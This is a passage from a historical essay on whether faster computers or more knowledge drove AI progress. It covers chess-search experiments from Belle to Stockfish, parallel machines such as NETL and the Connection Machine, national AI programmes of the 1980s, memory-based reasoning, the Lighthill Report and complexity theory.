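| Chess 4.7 (1978) | 3,600 | about 2050 (version 4.9) | 2120 ± 490 |
| Belle (1983) | about 160,000 | above 2200 | 2180 ± 300 |
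| Cray Blitz (1983) | – | above 2200 | 2265 ± 350 |
| Hitech (1988) | about 175,000 | above 2400 | 2495 ± 270 |

The estimates of playing strength have wide margins of error. Belle examined 44 times as many positions as Chess 4.7 but was probably only 100 to 200 rating points stronger. Hitech was hardly faster than Belle but seems to have been at least 200 points stronger. Its designers had given it more chess knowledge and improved its search. Neither comparison isolates the effect of speed, because the programs differed in many other ways.

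### The selective programs

Several teams still believed in selective search. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik spent years on Pioneer, a program meant to examine only the few lines a master would consider, but it never played in a championship.

Chaos, a program from the University of Michigan, was more successful. It used a more selective search and a more complicated evaluation than its rivals, examined far fewer positions and took up as much memory as half a dozen of them. It beat Chess 4.0 at the first world computer championship in 1974, and in 1980 it tied for first place with Belle, which won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence so far that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge, an idea he said AI researchers were still reluctant to accept. But a playoff between two programs that have just tied is weak evidence, because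 a player rated 100 points below an opponent still scores 36 per cent on average.

David Wilkins's program Paradise provides better evidence for the value of knowledge. It analysed a position in detail, made a few plans for winning material and checked them with a small search, often examining only one move in each position. On a standard set of sharp middle-game positions, it found the best move more often than Chess 4.4, Tech or a typical class A player. It took nine times as long as the other programs, but it was written in interpreted Lisp, which by Moravec's estimate made a program 10 to 100 times slower. In efficient machine code, it might have been at least as fast as the others. But all the test positions contained a way to win material, and Paradise never had to play a whole game.

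The weaknesses of the full-width programs were clearest in endgames. In 1979 Duchess, from Duke University, reached a winning position against Chaos and then moved its pieces back and forth for dozens of moves. Frey described a simple winning plan for White, but finding it required looking much further ahead than any program could. The organisers stopped the game after 110 moves and awarded it to Duchess. Each extra ply of search would have helped only slightly, whereas a person sees that the pawns have to advance and works out the details later.

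A related problem, the horizon effect, can persist even when a program searches deeper. A program about to lose its queen may give up pawns one after another, delaying the capture until it lies beyond the search depth and the program scores the queen as safe. In one of Marsland's examples, a program searching eight plies would throw away four pawns this way.

In some endgames, however, computing power revealed errors in what experts believed. Chess players thought that a rook defending against a queen had to stay close to its king. Thompson used a computer to work backwards from every possible win and found that the rook could often move away safely and hold out for as many as 31 moves. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against Belle within the 50 moves that the rules allow. Browne failed at first, but after studying the endgame he tried again and captured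 the rook on the fiftieth move.

### What a doubling of speed is worth

In his 1978 thesis, Gillogly plotted a "technology curve". According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it shows playing strength against the base-two logarithm of the number of positions a machine examines per second. The curve is a straight line if every doubling of speed adds the same number of rating points.

Monroe Newborn, who organised the American championships, compared programs' tournament results with the number of positions each could examine in three minutes. He concluded that doubling a program's speed was worth about 100 rating points. But the fastest machines may also have run the best programs, which would make speed look more valuable than it was.

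Thompson avoided this problem by having Belle play against itself. The two sides had the same knowledge, but one searched a ply deeper. In his first experiment, published in 1982, he played 100 games at depths of three to eight plies, and each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In the second, published in 1983, he and Condon played 300 games at depths of four to nine plies, with every version playing every other, and the average gain was 217 points per ply.

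Comparing these results with Newborn's requires knowing how much work each additional ply takes. Condon and Thompson used a branching factor of 5.5, slightly below the theoretical 5.9. Searching one ply deeper then requires 5.5 times the speed, or about 2.46 doublings (log₂ 5.5). At 100 points per doubling, that is 246 points per ply, exactly what Thompson had found in 1982. The exactness of the match is a coincidence, since neither figure was that precise.

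Berliner and his colleagues used the same method in 1990 to compare speed and knowledge directly. They removed some of Hitech's chess knowledge to make a version called Lotech, and had both programs play at search depths of four to nine plies. The table includes a later experiment with a program called The Turk. The last column is approximate because the table uses the same branching factor for every program.

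| Program | Depths | Games in total (per pairing) | Points per ply | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle (1982) | 3–8 | 100 (20) | 246 | 100 |
| Belle (1983) | 4–9 | 300 (20) | 217 | 88 |
| Hitech (1990) | 4–9 | 1,056 (16), with Lotech | 195 | 79 |
| Lotech (1990) | 4–9 | 1,056 (16), with Hitech | 232 | 94 |
| The Turk (1997) | 3–9 | 480 (80) | 200 | 81 |

Lotech gained 37 points more per ply than Hitech. If the difference is real, deeper search slowly makes up for missing knowledge. When both versions search deeper by the same amount, Lotech makes up 100 points after 2.7 more plies, which takes about a hundred times as much computing.

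Regan quotes Berliner's group as concluding that small increases in depth cannot overcome a large enough gap in knowledge, and that deeper search alone would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. But in the same year, the builders of Deep Thought, another Carnegie Mellon machine, predicted that a successor searching 14 or 15 plies, with some lines going much deeper, would reach a rating of 3400.

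That successor was IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Regan places the result between the two predictions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, nearly 16 doublings more than Chess 4.7, so Newborn's rule would give it a rating of about 3700. Regan estimates its rating at 2850, based on its moves in the Kasparov match. That is a gain of only 46 points per doubling, even though its designers had also given it far more chess knowledge.

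### Heinz's longer matches

Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, argued that the earlier experiments were too short to support any confident figure. If a program scores a share w of the points in n games, the standard error is:

√(w(1 − w)/n)

If the deeper version scores 75 per cent in 20 games, the standard error is nearly 10 percentage points and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 per cent. This corresponds to an advantage of between about 40 and 480 rating points. Heinz estimated that at least 1,000 games per match were needed to detect diminishing returns.

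His criticism matters more to the question of how much each extra ply helped than to whether deeper search helped at all. Thompson's 100 games are enough to show that the deeper version of Belle was better on average, but they cannot show whether the eighth ply was worth less than the fourth, which any extrapolation to world championship level depends on.

Heinz ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. Of these, 2,500 tested whether the set of openings was fair to both sides, and 14,650 were between versions whose search depths differed by one ply.

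| Depths compared | Games | Deeper version won | Drawn | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 84 |

The advantage from an extra ply fell by about half over this range. The confidence intervals for the last four matches lie entirely below those for the first two, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The deeper version lost about one game in nine throughout, but it won less and drew more as the matches progressed.

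Heinz tested only one program, and he could not say exactly how fast the returns were falling. His points per ply are not directly comparable with Belle's, because Fritz skipped some unpromising moves and extended some lines beyond the nominal depth, so an extra ply did not necessarily require 5.5 times the work.

Another kind of experiment found no such decline. In 1997 Hyatt and Newborn had a program called Crafty search 347 positions to a depth of 14 plies and recorded how often each extra ply changed its choice of move. From the ninth ply onwards, it still chose a new move about 15 to 17 per cent of the time. Together with Heinz's results, this suggests that a deeper search keeps finding moves the program rates higher, but that these improvements decide fewer games.

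### Separating software from hardware

Most of the progress in computer chess came from programs and machines improving at the same time. Running a modern program at the speed of an old machine can separate the two effects. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) did this with Stockfish 8, a free engine released in 2016. One copy played another that had half as much thinking time, and both times were halved for each new match until they corresponded to the speeds of early personal computers.

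Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400 at full speed. It still reached about 3000, well above Kasparov, at the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a home computer chip of 1997. It matched him at the speed of a 486 chip that was on sale in 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do this in 1997. In this experiment, the newer software's advantage was equivalent to between 100 and 1,000 times more computing power. These figures are rough, since ratings from matches between computers may not correspond to ratings against people.

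The gain from each doubling shrank as the engine got more time. At the top of the range, doubling the time added only 14 points in the first 100-game match, which was too short to give an exact figure. A similar test of another engine, Houdini 3, shows the decline more clearly. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, from 256,000 to 512,000 added 134, and from 2 million to 4 million added 79.

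In 1978, Chess 4.7 examined about 360,000 positions in 100 seconds and had a rating of little more than 2100. Houdini 3 would have a rating of about 2850 with the same number of positions, so better software added some 700 points. The gain from software is smaller if Houdini does more work on each position. The calculation also assumes that Houdini has a rating of 3200 at 4 million positions per move.

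Regan describes a 2014 test in which a new chess engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine on hardware fifty times as fast. Ten years of programming had therefore improved play more than five doublings of speed would have.

Much of the improvement came from a new kind of selective search. Modern engines search most moves less deeply if they come late in the ordering. They also stop searching a position if they find that they could skip a turn and still be ahead. Regan estimates that searching late moves less deeply is enough to reduce the effective branching factor to below 2, from the 6 that alpha-beta achieves alone. With a factor of 2, Chess 4.7 could have reached a nominal depth of 18 plies by searching its 360,000 positions, instead of about seven.

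Condon and Thompson wrote in 1983 that selective search might be a faster way to achieve strong play but would require "an intellectual break-through". The breakthrough that eventually came was to use quick, shallow searches to decide where to search deeply, whereas the plausible-move generator of Chess 3.6 relied on a programmer's description of good moves. An engine that searches this way still makes mistakes, but it can often correct them at the next depth because it postpones the other moves instead of discarding them.

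### Why speed worked in chess

Chess meets the test that McCarthy set for Moravec's brute-force solution to vision, because a slow computer running Belle's program would have chosen the same moves as Belle, given enough time. Thompson relied on this in his experiments, fixing the depth of each search and letting it run as long as necessary. Chess programmers already had a method that improved with speed and could demonstrate it before the faster machine existed, but nobody had such a method for interpreting a photograph.

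The method depends on exact rules. A program can list every legal move and compute the resulting position without error, so a search of eight plies contains no more errors about the board than a search of one. A robot that plans eight actions ahead has to estimate the result of each, and its errors accumulate. A chess program can also judge positions quickly by counting the pieces. This is crude, but it is right often enough for a deeper search to produce good play.

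Even with these advantages, strength grew steadily only because computing power grew exponentially. If speed doubles every 18 months, a program with a branching factor of 5.5 gains one ply about every three years and eight months. The board game Go has roughly 250 possible moves in a typical position, so even perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would multiply the work by about 16 for each ply. At the same rate of hardware progress, a Go program would gain one ply every six years. It also cannot judge a position by counting the stones.

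## Massively parallel computers as a route to machine intelligence

Belle got its speed from circuits built only to play chess. Moravec, Scott Fahlman and Daniel Hillis wanted similar gains for other parts of intelligence, and each designed a machine with at least a thousand processors. By the mid-1970s processors were becoming cheap, so the harder problem was getting them to cooperate. A processor that needs another's result must wait for it. *Communications Architecture in the Connection Machine System* (1987) calls instant communication among any set of processors obviously desirable and obviously impossible, so every design is a compromise.

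### Moravec's sorting network

In his 1976 essay, Moravec described a machine in which each processor would have its own memory and send messages to the others. In every cycle, each processor could send one message to any other, and the network would deliver to each processor the most urgent message addressed to it. He rejected a single shared memory because it would need between a thousand and a million separate connections and would cost far more than the processors.

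The network works by sorting. Its basic part compares two numbers and sends the smaller out on one wire and the larger on another. Kenneth Batcher had shown in 1968 how to combine such parts into a network that sorts a whole list. Moravec used two of these sorters, with some extra circuitry between them. Suppose that processors 1 and 2 both send a message to processor 3, and that processor 1's message is more urgent:

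1. The first sorter arranges all the messages by destination and then by urgency. The two messages for processor 3 end up side by side, with processor 1's in front.
2. The network merges a blank message for every processor into the list. The blank for processor 3 goes to the front of its group.
3. The network swaps the contents of each blank with those of the message just behind it, if both have the same destination. The blank for processor 3 now carries processor 1's message.
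4. The second sorter sends the blanks to their destinations and returns the other messages to their senders. Processor 3 receives processor 1's message. Processor 1 gets back an empty one, which means that delivery succeeded, and processor 2 gets back its own message and can try again.

Moravec counted the chip packages needed for 1,024 processors:

1,152 (first sorter) + 384 (merger) + 2,688 (second sorter) = 4,224 packages

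This is about four per processor. The number per processor grows slowly with the size of the machine, reaching about 13 for a million processors. If each wire carried 100 million bits a second, a message would take two microseconds to get through, and a new set of messages could enter every 0.7 microseconds. Moravec seems to have counted the layers of only two equal sorters. Counting all three stages raises the delay to about 2.2 microseconds.

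He thought a thousand processors would be enough for human equivalence if each was sufficiently large and fast. By his estimate of the brain's computing power, each would have to match a thousand KA-10s. Such a processor would execute about 700 instructions between messages, so the network would be too slow for it, although fast for the processors of 1976.

Moravec sketched a parallel version of Lisp for programming the machine. A Lisp program consists of functions, and a processor can usually work out one input to a function without knowing the others. To evaluate F(a, b, c), a processor would send a, b and c to three free processors, collect their answers, and send those answers and the definition of F to another processor. The gain is greatest when a function calls itself several times, as in a tree search, where the work spreads to more processors at every level.

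The program's lists would be spread over all the processors. Reading an item from another processor's memory takes a message and a reply, so creating a new item would often be faster than reading an old one. Moravec also removed the commands that change existing lists, so each processor could keep copies of items it used often without the copies going out of date.

A program that searches every branch at once cannot use the result from one branch to skip another, as alpha-beta pruning does. In chess, perfect pruning reduces the search by a factor of about 600 at four plies and 21,000 at six. At four plies, 1,024 processors without pruning would therefore be less than twice as fast as one processor with it, and at six they would be about 20 times slower. Programmers can combine pruning with parallel search, but then some processors have to wait for others.

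Moravec imagined one group of processors filtering television pictures, another working out the geometry of the scene and a third reasoning about it in Lisp. He made no new claim about how intelligence works. He admitted that his software was "only partly baked" and expected experience with a real machine to make even a careful design look naive. He recommended building a moderate-sized version because simulating the machine on an ordinary computer would be too slow to teach anyone much, but the design was never built.

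### Fahlman's NETL

Fahlman was more interested in knowledge than in raw speed. His MIT thesis, *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge* (Fahlman, 1977), became the 1979 book *NETL*. Its main example is an elephant named Clyde. Anyone who learns that Clyde is an elephant immediately seems to know how many legs he has and whether he would make a good pet in a small flat. A program can store such facts under "elephant", "mammal" or "animal", but it then has to search for the ones that apply to Clyde, and the search gets slower as the program acquires more facts. Programmers tried to limit the search with special procedures that directed it to the most likely places, but these could fail on any question the programmer had not foreseen.

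Fahlman proposed a system, NETL, that would search its whole network of concepts at once. It would have a small piece of hardware, called a node, for every concept and another, called a link, for every relation between concepts. Each node could hold about a dozen one-bit markers. An ordinary serial computer, the controller, would broadcast commands to all the nodes and links at the same time.

Suppose someone asks which elephants are circus performers. NETL finds the overlap of the two sets as follows:

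1. The controller places marker 1 on the node for "elephant".
2. It orders every membership link to copy marker 1 from the more general node to the more specific one. It repeats the order until the marker has reached every kind of elephant and every individual elephant.
3. It does the same with marker 2, starting from "circus performer".
4. It orders every node that has both markers to set marker 3.
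5. It asks the nodes with marker 3 to report, and Clyde's node replies.

If each set has a million members, none more than ten levels down, steps 2 and 3 take ten rounds each. The last two steps bring the total to 22 rounds, or about a hundred commands, since most rounds take four or five. A serial computer would normally have to visit both sets, up to two million nodes in all. If it had already stored one set in a form that allowed quick checking, it would still have to go through the other. Fahlman thought NETL could be a million times faster on a shallow tree with millions of nodes.

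The same method works for questions about relations. To find out whether any royal person owns a weapon, the controller spreads marker 1 down from "royal person" and marker 2 down from "weapon". It then searches for every "owns" link with marker 1 at one end and marker 2 at the other. This search finds King Arthur's ownership of Excalibur no matter how many kings and swords the network contains.

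Fahlman tested NETL only in simulation, on a PDP-10. In a network of a few hundred nodes and links about animals, simple questions took 200 to 400 simulated cycles and 0.3 to 0.6 seconds of computer time. He estimated that marking a whole network of 10,000 elements would take up to a minute. At about 20,000 elements, the network would fill all the memory that a PDP-10 program could address, so the simulation would run out of storage before it became too slow to use.

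In real hardware, every link needed private wires to its nodes, because a shared wire could carry only one signal at a time. Every new fact also required new connections. Fahlman called this wiring problem the key obstacle to building the machine.

Fahlman did not expect parallel hardware to replace knowledge. He thought that an average person knew millions of concepts and that a machine with human-like intelligence would need a comparable store. NETL would find stored facts quickly, but someone would still have to supply them, and the serial controller would still handle harder reasoning. Because neurons are slow, he found this kind of parallelism more plausible for the brain than a fast serial search, but he said he had no direct evidence for it.

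### The Connection Machine

Hillis, also at MIT, found a way round the wiring problem. In his design, each cell is a tiny processor with its own memory, where it stores the addresses of the cells it has to communicate with. Messages travel from cell to cell over fixed wires until they reach the right address, so adding a fact only requires storing new addresses.

Hillis (1981) explained why he wanted a massively parallel computer in the memo *The Connection Machine (Computer Architecture for the New Wave)*. Programs that used a few hundred facts already took minutes to make decisions that they needed to make in seconds, and he wanted them to use a few million. He doubted that a faster serial computer could close this gap. Even one that fitted inside a six-inch cube would need about a nanosecond to send a signal from corner to corner, which would limit it to less than a hundred times the speed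 of existing machines.

The cells could also do things that NETL could not. A marker records only that a node belongs to a set, so a marker machine would need a different marker for each man to find every man in a family tree who is his own father. Hillis's cells could send one another addresses, which let every cell trace its own connections at the same time.

The memo proposed a machine of a million cells and a prototype of about 128,000, with 64 on each chip. Hillis's thesis, *The Connection Machine* (1985), describes a prototype with 65,536 cells, 16 on each chip. Each cell has 4,096 bits of memory and a processor that handles one bit at a time, so adding two eight-bit numbers takes eight steps. One controller sends the same instruction to every cell, and each cell executes or skips it according to a bit in its own memory. When a program has to treat some cells differently from others,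 it processes one group while the rest are idle.

The machine's 4,096 chips form a 12-dimensional cube. Each chip has a 12-bit address and a wire to each of the 12 chips whose addresses differ from its own by a single bit. A message crosses one wire for every bit in which the sender's address differs from the receiver's, so it crosses at most 12 wires unless traffic forces a detour. On a 64 by 64 grid, a message between opposite corners would have to cross 126. When two messages need the same wire, one waits. If a chip has no room left for waiting messages, it sends one in the wrong direction.

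Hillis put the machine's peak speed at about 1,000 MIPS for 32-bit additions, half of what Tucker and Robertson later reported. Moving data between cells was slower than working on it inside them. The cells could exchange 200 billion bits a second with their own memories. By Hillis's detailed calculation, the network could carry about 10 billion bits a second between randomly chosen cells, although his summary of the design lists only a tenth of that. In the worst case, the network carried only 32 million bits a second.

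The design suited low-level vision, where a program does the same thing to every point of a picture. The pictures from Moravec's robot had 256 by 256 points, which is exactly one per cell. At the speed Moravec assumed for the KA-10, a million instructions a second, filtering such a picture took about 150 instructions for each point. If the Connection Machine needed 150 eight-bit additions for the same job, at 0.75 microseconds per bit, the whole picture would take:

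150 × 8 × 0.75 microseconds = 900 microseconds

The KA-10 took at least ten seconds, so the Connection Machine would be about 11,000 times as fast, not counting the time to load the picture. Moravec had estimated that human vision was equivalent to 1.6 million KA-10s, or 100,000 after his discount. By this rough calculation, the Connection Machine was about 9 to 140 times too slow to match human vision. Computer vision in the late 1980s fell short of human sight by much more than that, which supports McCarthy's objection that the program was missing.

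Hillis's thesis begins with the prediction that people will build a thinking machine "someday, perhaps soon". He recommended a 1979 paper by Moravec on the need for raw power and parallelism as "fun-to-read", but his own explanation of why computers were slow was that they wasted most of their hardware:

| | Parts | Switches per second, each | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10^10 neurons | 10^3 | 10^13 |
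| Large computer | 10^9 transistors | 10^9 | 10^18 |

On these figures, the computer has 100,000 times the brain's capacity (Hillis wrote 10,000). About 97 per cent of the silicon was memory, and the processor could reach only a few locations in it at a time, so almost all the transistors were idle. Hillis hoped to use them by combining memory and processing in every cell.

Idle transistors are an incomplete explanation for why people were so much better than computers at describing a picture. Hillis estimated that a real computer performed less than a thousandth of the possible 10^18 switching events, but a thousandth would still be a hundred times the brain's total. Idle transistors could explain the gap only if the true fraction was much smaller. Hillis also accepted that nobody fully understood the algorithms of thinking, but he did not estimate how much of the gap was due to that.

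### What became of the semantic networks

NETL had inspired the Connection Machine, but few people used the machine for networks like NETL's. In a newsgroup post, *Re: NETL / Scott Fahlman*, Fahlman (1991) called this surprising and suspected that the machine was too small for such networks, though large enough for many other tasks. The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* lists fluid dynamics and stock-market trading among the machine's applications.

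Figures in Hillis's 1981 memo support Fahlman's suspicion. A link uses one cell and has three connections, one to each of the two concepts it joins and one to a node for the type of link. Each node uses almost as many cells as it has connections. A network therefore needs nearly four cells per link, so 65,536 cells would hold slightly more than 16,000 links. That is hardly more than Fahlman had expected to fit into a PDP-10. The cells of the finished machine had much more memory than those in the memo, so each could do the work of several, but only one after another.

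Fahlman had moved on from NETL by then. He had tried to design a version that could handle degrees of certainty, and found it so hard to build by hand that he decided such systems had to learn. He spent the following years on neural networks.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

Governments began spending heavily on parallel computers in the early 1980s. In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, which was planned to last ten years. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, based its work on logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Its engineers measured speed in logical inferences per second, where one inference is roughly one application of a rule.

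Computers of the time performed 10,000 to 100,000 inferences a second, and ICOT aimed for 100 million to 1 billion. The planners assumed that an inference takes 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions, which would put the target between 10,000 and 1 million MIPS. The upper figure matches Moravec's estimate of what human equivalence would require. But Solomonoff was right that the Japanese plan relied on expert systems as well as a very fast computer. The planners wanted machines that would draw on large stores of knowledge, understand speech and translate between languages.

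The project cost more than 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. By then ICOT had built parallel machines with up to 512 processors, and the fastest ran at around 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the target range. Companies made little use of these machines. Ordinary workstations had become much faster, and few programmers outside the project used its languages. The ministry gave the software away.

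The American programme, Strategic Computing, began in 1983, partly in response to the Japanese one. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years and spent around $1 billion over ten. It wanted three military demonstrations: a vehicle that drove itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

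DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision alone would require 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS (million instructions per second), when the fastest conventional machines reached 30 or 40. To plan its route, the vehicle would use an expert system of about 6,500 rules that applied 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems applied at most about 100 a second.

In 1985 the vehicle followed a kilometre of road at about 3 kilometres an hour, and by 1987 it could reach about 20. Shadows and changing light confused it, as they had confused Moravec's cart. DARPA ended the project by the end of the decade. Strategic Computing also helped pay for the Connection Machine, which DARPA wanted for its own sake as well as for the demonstrations.

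Both programmes combined fast hardware with hand-written knowledge, so neither was a clean test of the raw power argument. When the vehicle misidentified a shadow as the edge of the road, the cause may have been a slow computer, a faulty program, or both. The Japanese result is easier to interpret. ICOT made logic programs run at least a thousand times faster than in 1982, but this was not enough for them to understand speech or translate well.

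### Rules compared with stored examples

Two projects from 1986 show how much the benefit of parallel hardware depends on the program. Anoop Gupta, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, studied rule-based programs of the kind used in expert systems. In each cycle, such a program compares its rules with its current facts, chooses a rule whose conditions are true, and applies it, which changes a few of the facts.

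Gupta simulated several large rule-based programs on parallel hardware and found that they ran only about ten times faster, even though a program with a thousand rules looks ideal for a thousand processors, each checking one rule.

The main reason is that each cycle has little work to share. An efficient serial program stores which conditions were already true and checks only the rules that mention a changed fact, usually a few dozen, so most of the thousand processors would have nothing to do. Those few dozen rules also take unequal amounts of time. Suppose 30 rules take one unit of time each on average, but the slowest takes three. A serial computer needs 30 units and a parallel one needs at least three, however many processors it has, so the speedup cannot exceed tenfold. The next cycle has to wait for the slowest rule because it depends on which rule the program applies in this one.

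Gupta suggested splitting the work on each rule into smaller pieces, so that slow rules delayed the others less, and using 32 to 64 fast processors instead of thousands of slow ones. A tenfold gain would have raised the expert system in DARPA's vehicle from about a hundred rules a second to a thousand, but it would still have needed a further sevenfold gain from faster processors or better programs.

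Craig Stanfill and David Waltz worked for Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine. They proposed having the computer search a large collection of solved cases for those most like a new case, instead of using rules. They called this memory-based reasoning. Stanfill and Waltz thought that the memory of specific episodes was the foundation of intelligence, whereas most AI researchers assumed that expert knowledge consisted mainly of rules.

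Their first program, MBRtalk, pronounced English words without any rules of pronunciation. Each processor held one letter from a dictionary word, the letters around it, and its sound. To pronounce the "c" in "cider", the controller would broadcast the letter and its neighbours to every processor. The processors would simultaneously calculate how much their own examples differed from this one. The closest examples might come from "city" and "circle", and the program would choose the sound they shared.

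This work divides almost perfectly among processors, because every example needs the same comparison and no comparison depends on another. 65,536 processors can check 65,536 examples in the time one processor takes to check one, and picking out the closest matches adds a few more steps. A rule-based program, by contrast, runs many short cycles in strict order. Extra processors can shorten each cycle, but they cannot start one before the previous one finishes.

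The comparison is a little unfair to rules, because Gupta measured his tenfold gain against serial programs that already avoided most of the unnecessary work. A serial computer can also avoid unnecessary work with stored examples, by indexing them so that it examines only the most likely ones. A parallel machine has less advantage over a well-indexed serial search than over one that checks every example.

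A later experiment measured how much human work this method could save. The US Census Bureau had an expert system that assigned industry and occupation codes to people's descriptions of their jobs. Around 1990, researchers from the bureau and Thinking Machines gave a Connection Machine 132,247 census returns that already had the right codes. For each new return, the machine searched all of them for the nearest matches and used their codes. This program took about four person-months to develop, compared with nearly 200 for the expert system, and it could code a larger share of the returns without human help.

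In this task, computing power replaced most of the labour of writing rules, which was the strongest evidence from parallel machines that speed can replace knowledge. But people had already supplied much of the knowledge by coding the returns used as examples. The developers also had to choose a measure of similarity, because two job descriptions can share most of their words and still belong to different occupations. Critics of memory-based reasoning argued that harder problems would need an explicit model of the subject and a way to reason from it. For example, a faster search of the files would not help a doctor whose patient is unlike any in them, because the doctor has to work out what is wrong from how the body functions.

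## The case for knowledge over computing power, 1955–1987

By the time the Connection Machine outdid the Census Bureau's expert system, most AI researchers had spent three decades expecting progress to come from better programs, and later from more knowledge, rather than from faster computers. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 named programming, not machine capacity, as the major obstacle. McCarthy and his colleagues argued that if a machine can do a job, someone can program a computer to simulate that machine.

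The other six topics in the proposal, such as language, abstraction and self-improvement, concern what a machine should do rather than its size or speed. The proposal asked for ten men for two months, in the hope of a significant advance on at least one topic. In 1955 the diagnosis was little more than a guess, because hardly anyone had written a program that reasoned, so there were few failures to explain. Better arguments came later, from programs that worked on small problems but failed on larger ones.

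### How little a faster machine adds to a search

Suppose that a program has b options at each step and examines every possible sequence of n steps. There are bⁿ sequences. A machine s times as fast can examine s times as many in the same time, so it looks k steps further, where bᵏ = s:

k = log s / log b

| Options at each step | Example | Extra steps from a millionfold speed-up | Extra steps from a billionfold speed-up |
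|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | true or false for each term in a logical formula | 19.9 | 29.9 |
| 5.9 | chess with perfectly ordered alpha-beta search | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| 10 | a simple planning problem | 6 | 9 |
| 35 | chess without pruning | 3.9 | 5.8 |

If each step of a plan has ten options, the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec said was missing would let a computer search plans six steps longer in the same time. A computer that checks a million sequences a second needs about three million years to check every 20-step plan. A computer a million times as fast needs about three years, but it needs about 30 billion years to check every 30-step plan.

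Knowledge works differently, because it can reduce b. If built-in rules cut the options at each step from 35 to 10, the same computer can search 54 per cent further (log 35 / log 10 is about 1.54). A 20-step search becomes one of 31 steps, while a millionfold speed-up would extend it only to 24. For searches shorter than about seven steps, the speed-up gains more. The advantage of knowledge also depends on the rules taking no computing time and never discarding the right option, as the plausible-move generator in Chess 3.6 sometimes did.

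### Lighthill's report

The best-known statement of this argument came from an outsider, Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician. Britain's Science Research Council asked him for an independent opinion of AI, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he identified the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as one general cause of the field's disappointments. Researchers in the 1950s and early 1960s had hoped to prove theorems by running general logical procedures on a computer, but those most involved now emphasised that the explosion had rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more computing power.

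Lighthill found that programs did well only when their programmers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about the problem. He praised DENDRAL, a Stanford program for working out the structure of molecules, for this reason. But he did not conclude that AI should collect more knowledge, because he thought that if people supplied the knowledge, the intelligence was theirs and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. A general-purpose intelligent program seemed to him as remote as ever.

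McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that heuristics are usually defined as devices for reducing it. He also thought Lighthill had missed how hard it is to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, in the same volume as Lighthill, objected that nobody could yet know how far good heuristics would overcome the explosion in a large store of knowledge.

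None of them blamed the hardware. Donald Michie of Edinburgh wanted British researchers to import a DECsystem-10, from the family of computers that included Moravec's KA-10, but even he wrote that the overriding reason was access to the programs American laboratories had written for it.

Lighthill reported some evidence that the machines were too small. Terry Winograd's program at MIT could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table in English, but a large computer was barely enough for a slow conversation. Programs that told everyday objects apart by sight used a discouraging amount of computer time. He treated this mostly as a warning about what would happen when researchers tried larger problems.

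### Problems that may have no short cut

A mathematical theory gave further reason for pessimism about fast machines. The Dartmouth proposal had called a problem well-defined if a machine can test whether a proposed answer is valid, and had asked for a way to measure the efficiency of solving such problems. A huge class of these problems, now called NP, contains those for which a computer can check an answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows with the problem's size n like n² or n³ instead of like 2ⁿ. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook found that a polynomial-time method for any one of certain NP problems, now called "NP-complete", would give such a method for every problem in NP. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 familiar problems are NP-complete, including versions of scheduling and route planning.

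The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n statements can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition gives three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more statements in the same time.

Most theorists believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial solution, but this question, P versus NP, is still open. Many had also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month.

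Even if P and NP are different, this weakens the raw power argument less than it seems to, because NP-completeness concerns exact answers in the worst case. People plan their errands without finding the shortest possible route, and a machine could do the same. The theory also applies to brains, which presumably do not solve NP-complete problems exactly either. It is a good reason to distrust general methods that are supposed to give perfect answers, on any hardware, but it cannot show how much hardware an ordinary, imperfect intelligence needs.

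### Knowledge instead of power

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, at MIT's AI laboratory, based a research programme on the failure of general methods. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) describes a typical theorem-proving program that does a presentable job with a small, carefully chosen set of facts but "grinds to an exponential stop" as its programmers relax the restrictions. They saw two kinds of theory about what to do next. Researchers could pursue the "power" theory by looking for new kinds of computer, such as parallel ones, or for better general methods of search and deduction, or they could pursue the "knowledge" theory by looking for better ways to express and use the many particular things an intelligent person knows.

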